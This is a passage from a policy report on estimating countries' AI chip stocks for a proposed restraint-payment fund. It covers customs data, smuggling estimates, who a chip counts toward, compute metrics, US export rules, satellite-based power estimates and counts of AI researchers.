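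Customs data cover almost every country, unlike the sales and owners datasets, and governments already collect them. But the international customs codes are much too broad to separate accelerators from ordinary processors and computers, as World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*, an unsigned site about trade data, points out. An analyst has to guess what share of a country's server imports is AI hardware and then divide its value by a price, so uncertainty about prices affects this estimate too.

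Two customs services record each international shipment, one as an export and the other as an import, and the paired records are called mirror data. When they disagree, one side has made a mistake, used a different convention or lied. In September 2026 Epoch reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

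Some of that gap could have legitimate causes. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in their figures, which adds a few per cent. They also tend to record where goods were made, while exporting countries tend to record where they are going. A server that a Malaysian factory sells through Singapore can therefore appear as an import from Malaysia in China's figures and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. But American prosecutors and reporters have also found chips being smuggled to China from Malaysia and its neighbours, which probably explains a good part of the gap.

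Suppose a fund had been paying Malaysia for restraint based on its accelerator stock, calculated as imports minus recorded exports. The missing $3.2 billion would still have been counted in that stock. At $35,000 per chip, a common price for an H100 including its server, that is about 91,000 chips. At $1,000 a year per H100e, the fund would have paid Malaysia $91 million a year for chips that were in China. This could have happened without anyone in the Malaysian government planning it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), Johari said that some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them.

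Mirror data protect a payer only if someone compares the records and uses the lower stock they imply. For Malaysia, that means using China's record of what arrived there. This works less well when both parties to a trade want to report the same false value. A state-owned importer could buy chips worth $25,000 each from a friendly trader abroad for $75,000 each and get the difference back through another deal. The recorded import value would triple, and the exporting country's customs record would match because the trader would declare the same invoice. The payer can get around this by counting chips instead of dollars, if it can get the model and quantity of each shipment.

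Records of individual shipments seem to reveal little of what goes missing. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth a total of about $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the gap Epoch found for Malaysia alone. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and it believes its findings understate the true volume.

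### Smuggled chips

Because of export controls, part of China's chip stock doesn't appear in sellers' accounts. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz estimates that part in two ways, from chips diverted out of the legal market and from chips resold in China. The two estimates should agree, since a smuggler has to do both with each chip.

The first route starts from indictments and investigative reporting that describe nearly 300,000 H100e that went missing or were diverted. The model lowers this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggled chips, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, a guess based partly on research into how much tax evasion and corporate fraud the authorities detect. The estimate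 depends mostly on this detection rate. If investigators had correctly identified 200,000 smuggled H100e, the total would be 250,000 at a rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at a rate of 10 per cent.

The second route starts from dealers inside China, dozens of whom reporters found openly offering banned chips, since selling them is legal there. Juniewicz multiplies the number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports. The two routes give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. Combined, they give 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

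The lower end of that range depends heavily on two cases. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company, although in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million of it reached China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could later catalogue only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. The two cases account for about nine-tenths of the H100e in Epoch's list of allegations, and no court has yet ruled on most of that list.

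The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100e. These figures are close to Epoch's, but they are weaker confirmation than they seem because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's 2024 figure and Epoch's count of dealers follows the same model.

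A payment formula would give states a reason to exaggerate their smuggled chips instead of hiding them. A state that wanted a higher baseline could claim to have bought chips off the books, and the payer would have no seller's record to check the claim against. The sensible course is to credit only chips that an inspector has seen or whose serial numbers can be traced to a sale. Few payers would object that this underpays a state that does rely on smuggled hardware.

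### Four answers for China

The estimates for China seem to conflict because they count different things. Juniewicz's 660,000 smuggled H100e are about 3 per cent of the world's stock, so that stock was around 22 million at the end of 2025. Her 300,000 alleged chips are about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made at home, which puts the legal stock near 1.2 million, or between 5 and 6 per cent of the world's, which is Epoch's ownership figure. Adding the 660,000 smuggled H100e raises China's share to between 8 and 9 per cent. The imports explorer's 10 per cent is slightly higher, but it covers a different period, up to June 2026, and uses a different method.

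Adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raises the total further. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, Aqib Zakaria added up every source he could find. Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD came to about 460,000 H100e (range 395,000 to 570,000), and smuggled chips to about 450,000. Most of the rest came from Chinese makers and from data centres abroad. His total was 2.8 million (90 per cent range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or around 13 per cent of the world's stock. Counting the chips China has access to, instead of only those it owns, more than doubles its share.

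Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, started from the work the chips have to do. He estimated that serving China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance would keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Since chips in use are on average 55 per cent busy, that work takes 431,000. He added 128,000 for training new models and got just under 560,000. He then assumed that only a fifth of all China's chips are at work at any moment, which brought the total to 2.8 million.

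The match between Corvino's and Zakaria's results is not strong confirmation, even though they compared them only when both had finished. Corvino's last assumption, 20 per cent, accounts for four out of five chips in his total. His range for it is 10 to 30 per cent, and the same workloads would imply 5.6 million H100e at the low end and 1.9 million at the high end. His two corrections for idle chips may also overlap. If the 20 per cent already allows for chips that are switched on but not busy, the total falls to about 1.4 million. Zakaria is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

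*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large clusters, puts the United States at about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset and China at 15 per cent. The dataset includes only clusters that the researchers found. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch's data on such clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

| What the estimate counts | China | Main weakness | A cheap way to raise it |
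|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own (Epoch AI) | just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled and rented chips | Buy foreign-run chips on paper and lease them back |
| Chips that ended up in China since 2022 (Epoch AI) | about 10% | Broad customs codes, unrecorded re-exports | Import chips and ship them on, or overstate invoices |
| Chips that Chinese companies can use (ChinaTalk) | 2.8m H100e, about 13% | Guesses about smuggling and rentals | Sign short leases before the count |
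| Known large clusters (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 15% | Only clusters that researchers found | Publicise every cluster, including idle ones |

Such a range would give a payer little basis for a payment. But chips should be much easier to count in most of the likely recipients than in China. Brazil and Poland, for example, make no accelerators and have less reason to smuggle them, and each probably has most of its large clusters at a few dozen sites that an inspector could visit. The harder problem is deciding which of the chips on their territory are their own.

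### Host, owner and user

Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. Here Malaysia is the host, a data-centre or cloud company is the owner, and a Chinese company is the user. Each has some control over the chips, so a formula could reasonably attribute them to any of the three. The Thai cluster that the White House claimed was linked to Moonshot AI raises the same difficulty.

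Rented capacity is large and hard to estimate. In April 2026 ChinaTalk put it at more than a third of China's computing power. By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, using a new model, put it at roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, which is about a fifth of the total and a third of the capacity that could train the most advanced models. That implies China now has access to around 6 million H100 equivalents, twice the April estimate. New chips explain part of the increase and the new model probably explains the rest, but ChinaTalk's figures don't show how much each contributed.

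Epoch tracks overseas chip capacity at sites with likely Chinese tenants, and about 94 per cent of it is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

A payment can change tenfold depending on whether it counts the chips a state hosts, owns or uses. Suppose a state hosts 100,000 H100e. American cloud companies own 70,000 of them and serve customers around the region. A Singaporean company owns another 20,000 and rents them to a Chinese one. A national telecoms company owns and uses the last 10,000, and local start-ups rent 15,000 of the American-owned chips. At $1,000 per H100e, the state would receive $100 million a year as host, $10 million as owner and $25 million as user.

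Officials like host counts because inspectors can enter the buildings where the chips are. But under a host count, a country can be paid for chips that foreign companies control. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for American licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The US government returned the applications without action. Had it approved them, a host-based fund at the same rate would have owed those three countries about $1.1 billion a year, mostly for the two companies' chips. A state could also raise its baseline by offering foreign companies cheap land and tax breaks, which would cost it far less than buying chips.

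A host government can tax a foreign-owned cluster, cut its electricity or seize it. Seizure is the strongest argument for crediting the cluster to the host, because a government determined to reach the frontier might try it. But the government would gain chips that last only three to six years, without the owner's engineers and probably without further supply from Nvidia, and other investors would leave. A foreign-owned cluster therefore has some value to a host that might pursue frontier AI, but much less than a cluster owned by the state or its companies.

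A host country that signs mainly gives up business. If it promises that nobody will train frontier models on its soil, foreign tenants who want to train them will move elsewhere, and it will lose rent, tax and some jobs. A payer can compensate for these losses separately, using the lost income as a guide, at a much lower rate than for giving up the option to train a frontier model. That option belongs to whoever could decide to start a training run on the chips and keep the model. For most foreign clusters, that is the owner, the tenant or a government that can give them orders.

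Counting chips by owner or by user also has problems. A user count would credit a state with chips that its companies rent abroad, which is fair if the lease runs for years. But companies can sign a lease the week before the count and drop it the week after. Genuine leases can also end suddenly. In early November 2026, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent. That would have cut a user count for China by 100,000 chips, even though no chips had moved.

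Data centre operators often can't say who uses the chips they host. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes analyst Royce Tan as saying that many operators sign confidentiality agreements with their clients. Colocation companies, which rent out floor space and power for other companies' machines, may know little about who uses those machines. Malaysia plans a law that would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, but the government doesn't expect to bring the bill to Parliament before 2027. The disclosure rules would cover only chips under American export control, so a Huawei cluster in Johor would not have to be declared.

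A fund should count each chip only once, whichever rule it adopts. Otherwise Malaysia could claim the 20,000 rented chips as host, Singapore as owner and China as user, and the fund would pay three times for the same option.

### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

Even a perfect list of chips has to be converted into one number, and the H100e counts only peak arithmetic speed. Chips often wait for data from their own memory or from other chips, so two chips with the same peak speed can differ a lot in how much useful work they do.

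The gap matters most for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The clearest example is Nvidia's H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic capacity, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has very fast memory, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. Epoch has built a separate inference index that includes memory and the links between chips.

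Peak arithmetic is still the better guide for a payer concerned with frontier training, and the H20's low score is roughly fair. It is a weaker guide if training increasingly consists of models practising tasks and learning from the results, because the practice is inference. A formula that kept counting chips in H100e for twenty years could end up measuring the wrong thing.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) has two definitions. Scher and colleagues compare chips by their speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch and ChinaTalk use 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast, and use the 16-bit speed for chips with no 8-bit mode. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode would count as one H100e under the first definition and half of one under the second. A treaty would have to specify one definition, and states that own such chips would care which one it used.

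Rated speed is also the maker's own claim about performance under ideal conditions. Epoch warns that Huawei's position as China's main supplier may not reflect real performance. A domestic maker could raise its country's index by designing chips with a high rating but too little memory to reach it, which would be cheaper than useful chips. Buyers of imported chips could also choose them for their ratings. At Epoch's estimated prices, a million dollars buys about 12 H100e as H20s, 40 as H100s and 67 as Blackwell chips. A ministry that wanted the payment would choose Blackwell, while a hospital group that bought H20s because they suited its work would add little to its country's baseline.

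### Chips built to fit a rule

Nvidia has twice designed chips around the numbers in an export rule, which suggests how chipmakers would respond to a payment formula. The American rule of October 2022 restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links.

In October 2023 the government replaced link speed with Total Processing Performance and performance density, which is the Total Processing Performance score divided by the chip's area. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that the density measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into one large machine. Full controls apply from a score of 4,800, or from 1,600 if the chip is dense enough, and a second tier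 starts at 2,400. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic performance and a score of about 2,370, just under the second tier's threshold.

Nvidia followed the rule and made up for lost arithmetic with memory, which the rule didn't measure. A restraint payment would instead encourage chips that are strong on the measured quality and weak on the rest. A payer can reduce this by scoring memory and links too, but adding parts to the score leaves more room to argue over their weights, and the IMF has spent years on such arguments.

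### American export rules as a source of data

The United States collects more information about where accelerators go than any other government, because Nvidia is American and its chips stay under American jurisdiction after export. The rules that produce this information have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes exceptions for small amounts of computing power and for approved data-centre companies. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. If it had enforced the rule, licence files would now cover chip exports to much of the world.

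The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a companion rule on chips that foundries make for outside designers, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS rules presume that certain advanced chips are data-centre accelerators unless the foundry or the packager can show otherwise. This matters for counting because chips from minor designers never appear in Nvidia's accounts and seldom in Epoch's.

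The current framework is the rule BIS released on 16 November 2026, which formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data centre is. The new rule also covers Chinese companies that rent computing power. Anyone who supplies chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know this will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, about 760 H100s. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that suppliers must look through the direct customer to the company behind it, and that a data centre which won't answer questions about its customers counts as suspect.

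The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Recipients with American headquarters don't need a licence in the first five countries, but their suppliers must report every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further end users, the product, its performance score, the quantity and the date.

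That is close to the record a restraint fund would want, because it would let a payer sort chips by host, owner and user and convert them to a common unit with one official score. BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year, so a small staff could read them all. An earlier BIS rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, goes further for certain exports. It requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment, and it requires applicants to list remote users in China and seven other countries.

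These files have several limits as a basis for payment. The American government holds them, and if it is also the payer, recipients may suspect that it reads them selectively. They cover a handful of countries, so they would include some information on Brazil but nothing systematic on Poland. They leave out Huawei's chips. They record sales, whereas a payment depends on what a state has now. A chip that later burned out or left the country would stay in the file until someone removed it. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

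BIS also designed these checks to catch people who hide chips. The files would be less help against a state that wants to be seen importing them. Such a state would fill in every form correctly, import 50,000 old or unneeded accelerators, and keep them in a warehouse. To catch that, an inspector would have to check whether the chips are running, and a fair formula would have to include a value for idle chips.

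### Checking where a chip is

One proposed remedy for unrecorded re-exports is to check each chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its circuits and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds must come from within 400 kilometres. A delayed reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can't seem nearer unless someone has extracted its key and put a copy close to the server.

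This is the useful direction for a payer worried about inflated counts, because a state that has shipped its accelerators abroad can't make them answer as quickly as they would at home. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singaporean server, while a chip in Johor could answer in a few. Because every chip has its own key, a state also couldn't get the same servers counted twice by showing them to inspectors at two sites.

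Timing a chip's replies is too coarse a check to show which side of a border the chip is on. Johor and Singapore are about 25 kilometres apart, so a signal makes the round trip in a quarter of a millisecond, and delays in ordinary network equipment can be longer than that. The check also needs a key that older chips may lack, and Chinese makers have no obvious reason to add one that a foreign payer would trust. Nor does it show who owns the chips. A cluster that a state rented for the week of the count, or one that a foreign company runs for foreign customers, would still pass.

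## Data-centre power and buildings as a measure

Accelerators are small and easy to move, but the buildings that hold them are not, and almost all the electricity the chips use leaves those buildings as heat. Outsiders can therefore estimate a site's computing capacity without its owner's help, by working out how much electricity the site can use and then how many chips that electricity could run. The first estimate is fairly good, but the second is much weaker.

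### From a satellite image to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the most detailed public version of this work. Researchers find sites through news reports, permits and images of freshly cleared land. They can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by its cooling units outside or on the roof, its rows of backup diesel generators, and its substation, which converts high-voltage power from the grid. Images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground or less are sharp enough to count the fans on each cooling unit.

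From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch built a model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and size of its fans. The calculation is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to servers, network equipment and storage, excluding the cooling system. The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

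A cooling product can differ from the model's prediction for its size by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch had another figure to compare, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of that figure, but Epoch had tuned the model partly on those figures. Epoch expects 80 per cent of the model's IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch first took the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover standard Amazon data centres because they have no obvious external fans.

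Other evidence narrows the range. Permits for diesel generators list their capacity, which often matches the site's peak demand, though the largest AI sites increasingly install less generator capacity than that. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch collected six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Substations can also help in estimating a data centre's power capacity. In Memphis, Tennessee, the local utility published the capacities of two substations at xAI's Colossus data centre, 8 MW and 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that a third substation, about the same size as the larger one, suggested another 150 MW, which the utility later confirmed.

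A payer that looked only at the grid supply would still have underestimated the power available to Colossus. In May 2025 the utility was supplying 150 MW, half of what xAI had requested, and xAI was also generating power on site. The Federation reports that aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permits for 15.

### From megawatts to chips

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Colossus had about 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and about 300 MW of power in March 2025. The two chips have the same peak arithmetic speed, so each counts as one H100e, and the site needed about 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per H100e. At that rate, a 150 MW site would hold about 100,000 H100e.

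Newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity, so the amount of compute a given amount of power can run depends on the chips. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for three large American sites and two Chinese ones. The last column shows how many H100e a site with 150 MW of IT power would have if it used the same mix of chips as the site in that row.

| Site | IT power | H100e | kW per H100e | H100e on 150 MW |
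|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 | 185,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 | 178,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon chips) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 | 118,000 |
| VNET Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.80 | 83,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 | 71,000 |

At $1,000 a year per H100e, a payer that knew only the megawatts could owe anything from $71 million to $185 million.

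The 1.5 kW figure for Colossus may not be comparable with the others in the table, which count only IT power. It is based on 300 MW, which matches the grid supply that xAI requested for the whole site, and that supply would include cooling. Epoch puts total facility power 20 to 50 per cent above IT power. If the 300 MW does include cooling, the computers at Colossus used 200 to 250 MW, or 1.0 to 1.25 kW per H100e, and Colossus 2 uses only a sixth to a third less power per H100e. A payer who compared total power at Colossus with IT power at Colossus 2 would conclude that efficiency had nearly doubled.

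According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every 7 months. Together, these trends suggest that computing capacity per megawatt is still doubling roughly every two years for the best hardware. A site with 150 MW of IT power could therefore hold about 100,000 H100e if it opened in 2024 and nearly twice that if it opened in 2026.

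A treaty that fixed the rate for converting power into compute would soon be out of date. Epoch AI projects that a 2028 building at one large campus will need only about 0.2 kW per H100e, a quarter of the rate at Colossus 2. But newer chips don't always improve the rate. Epoch projects that a sixth building at Horinger, due the same year, will need more than 3.5 kW per H100e, although its Huawei chips will be newer than those already there.

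For most sites, the number of chips is partly an assumption. When Epoch doesn't know which chips a building holds, it assumes they are the ones the owner was buying one quarter before the building opened, then divides the IT power by what those chips and their servers draw. The estimate therefore depends on the sales data that a payer would want to use it to check, and only the power figure is independent evidence.

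### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, published on 6 November 2026, shows how the method works in a country that discloses little. Huawei had announced the site, but Epoch had to estimate its size mostly from images. According to the study, builders began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Only two later had enough cooling for AI work, so Epoch left out the third, though a payer who counted buildings would have included it.

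Epoch then worked out when each building started operating. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers, but there was no water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch didn't count it as operating. By May, images showed cars parked outside and coloured smears on the tower fans, so Epoch counted it. The smears appear when a fan is spinning because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment.

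The Spanish technology site Xataka describes the study's next steps in *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. From the number and size of the towers, Epoch estimated 286 MW of cooling for four buildings, three of which were running. The substation's capacity was 6 per cent higher, at 304 MW, and the backup generators' was 20 per cent lower, at 230 MW. Using Huawei's sales and the usual delay before chips go into service, Epoch then estimated that the running buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together make 81,000 H100e.

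Even if Epoch is right about the type of chip, there is an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between about 58,000 and 113,000 H100e, assuming Epoch's usual error for IT power. Data on the substation and the generators don't narrow this range much, because they also measure only electricity.

The occupancy rate is another uncertain part of the estimate, and it matters more to a payer. Epoch multiplied the buildings' capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger district. If every rack were full, the estimate would rise by almost a third, to about 107,000 H100e. Satellite images can't show whether the racks are full, so a government that wanted a bigger payment could get one by reporting a higher occupancy rate.

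Epoch AI put Horinger at 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The newer figure for Colossus 2 in the table lowers this to 5.5 per cent. Measured by IT power, however, Horinger is 14 per cent of Colossus 2. The difference comes almost entirely from the chips, since Horinger's need about two and a half times as much electricity per H100e. Restraint payments based on megawatts would therefore give China about two and a half times as much per H100e for Horinger as the United States would get for Colossus 2.

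### How much of the world the estimates cover

Epoch's directory lists 99 AI data centres with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that the directory covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range from 30 to 78 per cent. The estimate relies on Epoch's own figure for chip sales, so an error in that figure would also distort the coverage figure. Two months earlier, with 86 sites, the estimate was 44 per cent. Adding 13 sites raised the share by only one point, presumably because companies were installing chips at unlisted sites almost as fast.

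Most of the sites are American. Epoch accepts smaller sites in other countries for balance, but it includes few sites that opened before 2024 and warns that many data centres under 100 MW may be missing. This is a serious gap for a restraint fund because many recipients would have only small sites. At the rates in the table, state C's 5,000 accelerators from the earlier example would need between 4 and 11 MW. They could fit in an ordinary office building, where images would show little. State A's 100,000 would need between 81 and 210 MW and would be hard to miss.

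### National electricity statistics

National electricity statistics would include small sites, but they can't separate AI from other computing. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and will use about 945 by 2030. The 2024 figure, about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, covers every kind of data centre, including those that run email, banking and video.

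Meters don't record what a server is doing, so any figure for AI's share comes from a model. The Agency estimates how many servers with accelerators are in use and how hard they work. Chen and colleagues assume that six large companies expand their sites by 15, 25 or 35 per cent and estimate what share of each company's work will be AI. These are sensible ways to forecast electricity demand, but a payer can't use a model that starts from the number of accelerators to check that number.

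Suppose a country's data centres use 10 TWh a year, which is 1,140 MW on average. If AI accounts for a tenth of that, total facility power is 30 per cent above IT power, and the sites draw 70 per cent of their capacity on average, the country has about 125 MW of IT power capacity for AI. At Colossus 2's H100e per megawatt, that is about 148,000 H100e. If AI's share is three-tenths, it is about 445,000. At $1,000 per H100e, the payment would be $148 million or $445 million, and nobody could tell from the electricity statistics which was right.

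No government seems to publish metered figures for AI alone. Ireland publishes metered consumption for data centres as a group, which most countries do not. The United States has no standard requirement for data centres to report energy use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) calls on Congress to create one, with separate figures for computers, cooling, training and inference. It notes that estimates of the energy used by one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, partly because researchers have little primary data. Malaysia won't have comparable figures until its planned disclosure law takes effect.

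### What a state could inflate, and at what price

A state could inflate its measured capacity much more cheaply if payments were based on megawatts instead of chips. Epoch estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and $12 billion on the land, the building and its power and cooling. At Colossus 2's rate, a gigawatt runs nearly 1.2 million H100e, so the whole site costs about $32,000 per H100e. A state that built everything except the servers and networks would pay about $10,000 per H100e. It could spend even less by leaving out most of the equipment inside and building only what satellites can photograph.

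Unused power connections are even cheaper. A state-owned utility could build a 500 MW substation beside a site that needs 50 MW, and factories could use the spare capacity later. The payer should ignore connections that draw no power, just as it should ignore requests in a connection queue.

Paying for electricity used would not solve the problem either, because a state could run heaters instead of chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity that one H100e needs at Colossus 2's rate costs about $600 for a year of continuous use. A fund that paid $1,000 for that much electricity would make it profitable to heat an empty hall. The state would also have to fake some of the cooling equipment, but it could use the heaters for years, whereas chips soon lose their value.

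The cheapest way to inflate the measure is to report ordinary servers as AI servers. A country with 30 MW of computers for its banks, telephone companies and tax office could report them as an AI site and collect payment for about 35,000 H100e without buying anything. Checking the cooling gives some protection, because AI racks use up to six times as much power as ordinary ones, according to Chen and colleagues, and so need denser cooling. Epoch used this check to rule out one zone at Horinger. The check is weaker in a building that holds both kinds of rack, because they share the cooling and a small group of AI racks can make the whole hall look like an AI site.

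Satellite images can show that an announced building isn't finished. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. According to the Federation of American Scientists, images from earlier that month showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a payer with a few images could still have refused to count the site. Such images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

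### Power as a check on the chip count

Electricity bills show whether a data centre is in use. A site with 150 MW of IT power and ordinary overheads can draw about 195 MW. Epoch puts average consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so the site should use between 85,000 and 114,000 megawatt-hours a month. An empty hall would use a tiny fraction of that. Monthly bills would also show when a site shut down or moved its chips elsewhere, which a yearly inspection could miss. But bills leave out power generated on site, as at Colossus, and they don't show what kind of chips used the electricity or who controls those chips.

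An inspector inside the building can answer most of these questions quickly. Nvidia sells its newer Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so 100,000 H100e fit into about 560 racks. The inspector could count those in a day and read serial numbers from a sample. Heaters, empty racks and tax-office servers would be obvious. Since inspectors count the chips directly, the payer needs power data mainly for the months between visits and for choosing which sites to visit.

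A state should declare the model of its chips as well as their number. If it declares 100,000 H100e of Huawei chips like those at Horinger, it should have about 210 MW of IT power. If images suggest only 100 MW, the state would have to explain the gap. The payer could send inspectors whenever the declared chips would need more than 1.4 times the estimated power. If Epoch's estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, this rule would flag about one honest site in ten, which is tolerable because flagged sites are inspected, not fined.

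A state with 100,000 H100e could still exploit the tolerance by reporting 140,000 of the same kind. It would collect an extra $40 million a year and have a fair chance of passing. It could also report old H100s as Blackwells, which would raise its count by more than half without changing its electricity use. The seller's records would expose the false model, and a visit would expose both kinds of false report. Idle chips are a harder problem when the payer takes the lower of the chip and power estimates, because they use almost no electricity. If Corvino's guess of 20 per cent utilisation for China is right, metered electricity use could understate the country's stock by up to a factor of five.

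## Counting researchers

Training a frontier model takes people who know how to do it as well as chips and electricity, so the example index gave weight to both researchers and accelerators. Researchers also stay useful longer than hardware, so a state that stops frontier work but keeps its engineers can buy new chips later and restart. Those engineers would have some catching up to do, but probably less than engineers in a state that was training its first ones.

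Headcount is a crude measure because a few researchers can matter far more than the rest. When Yang Zhilin returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, after a doctorate in the United States, he would have added only one to a count of researchers there. According to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), Moonshot has since raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models and other open Chinese ones.

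### Who gets counted

The best-known count of leading AI researchers is based on people who published papers at NeurIPS, a selective AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, sampled 675 authors from 2019 and recorded where each earned a first degree and where each worked. It did the same for 2022, when the conference accepted about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats these authors as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers. American institutions employed 59 per cent of the sample in 2019 and 42 per cent in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent.

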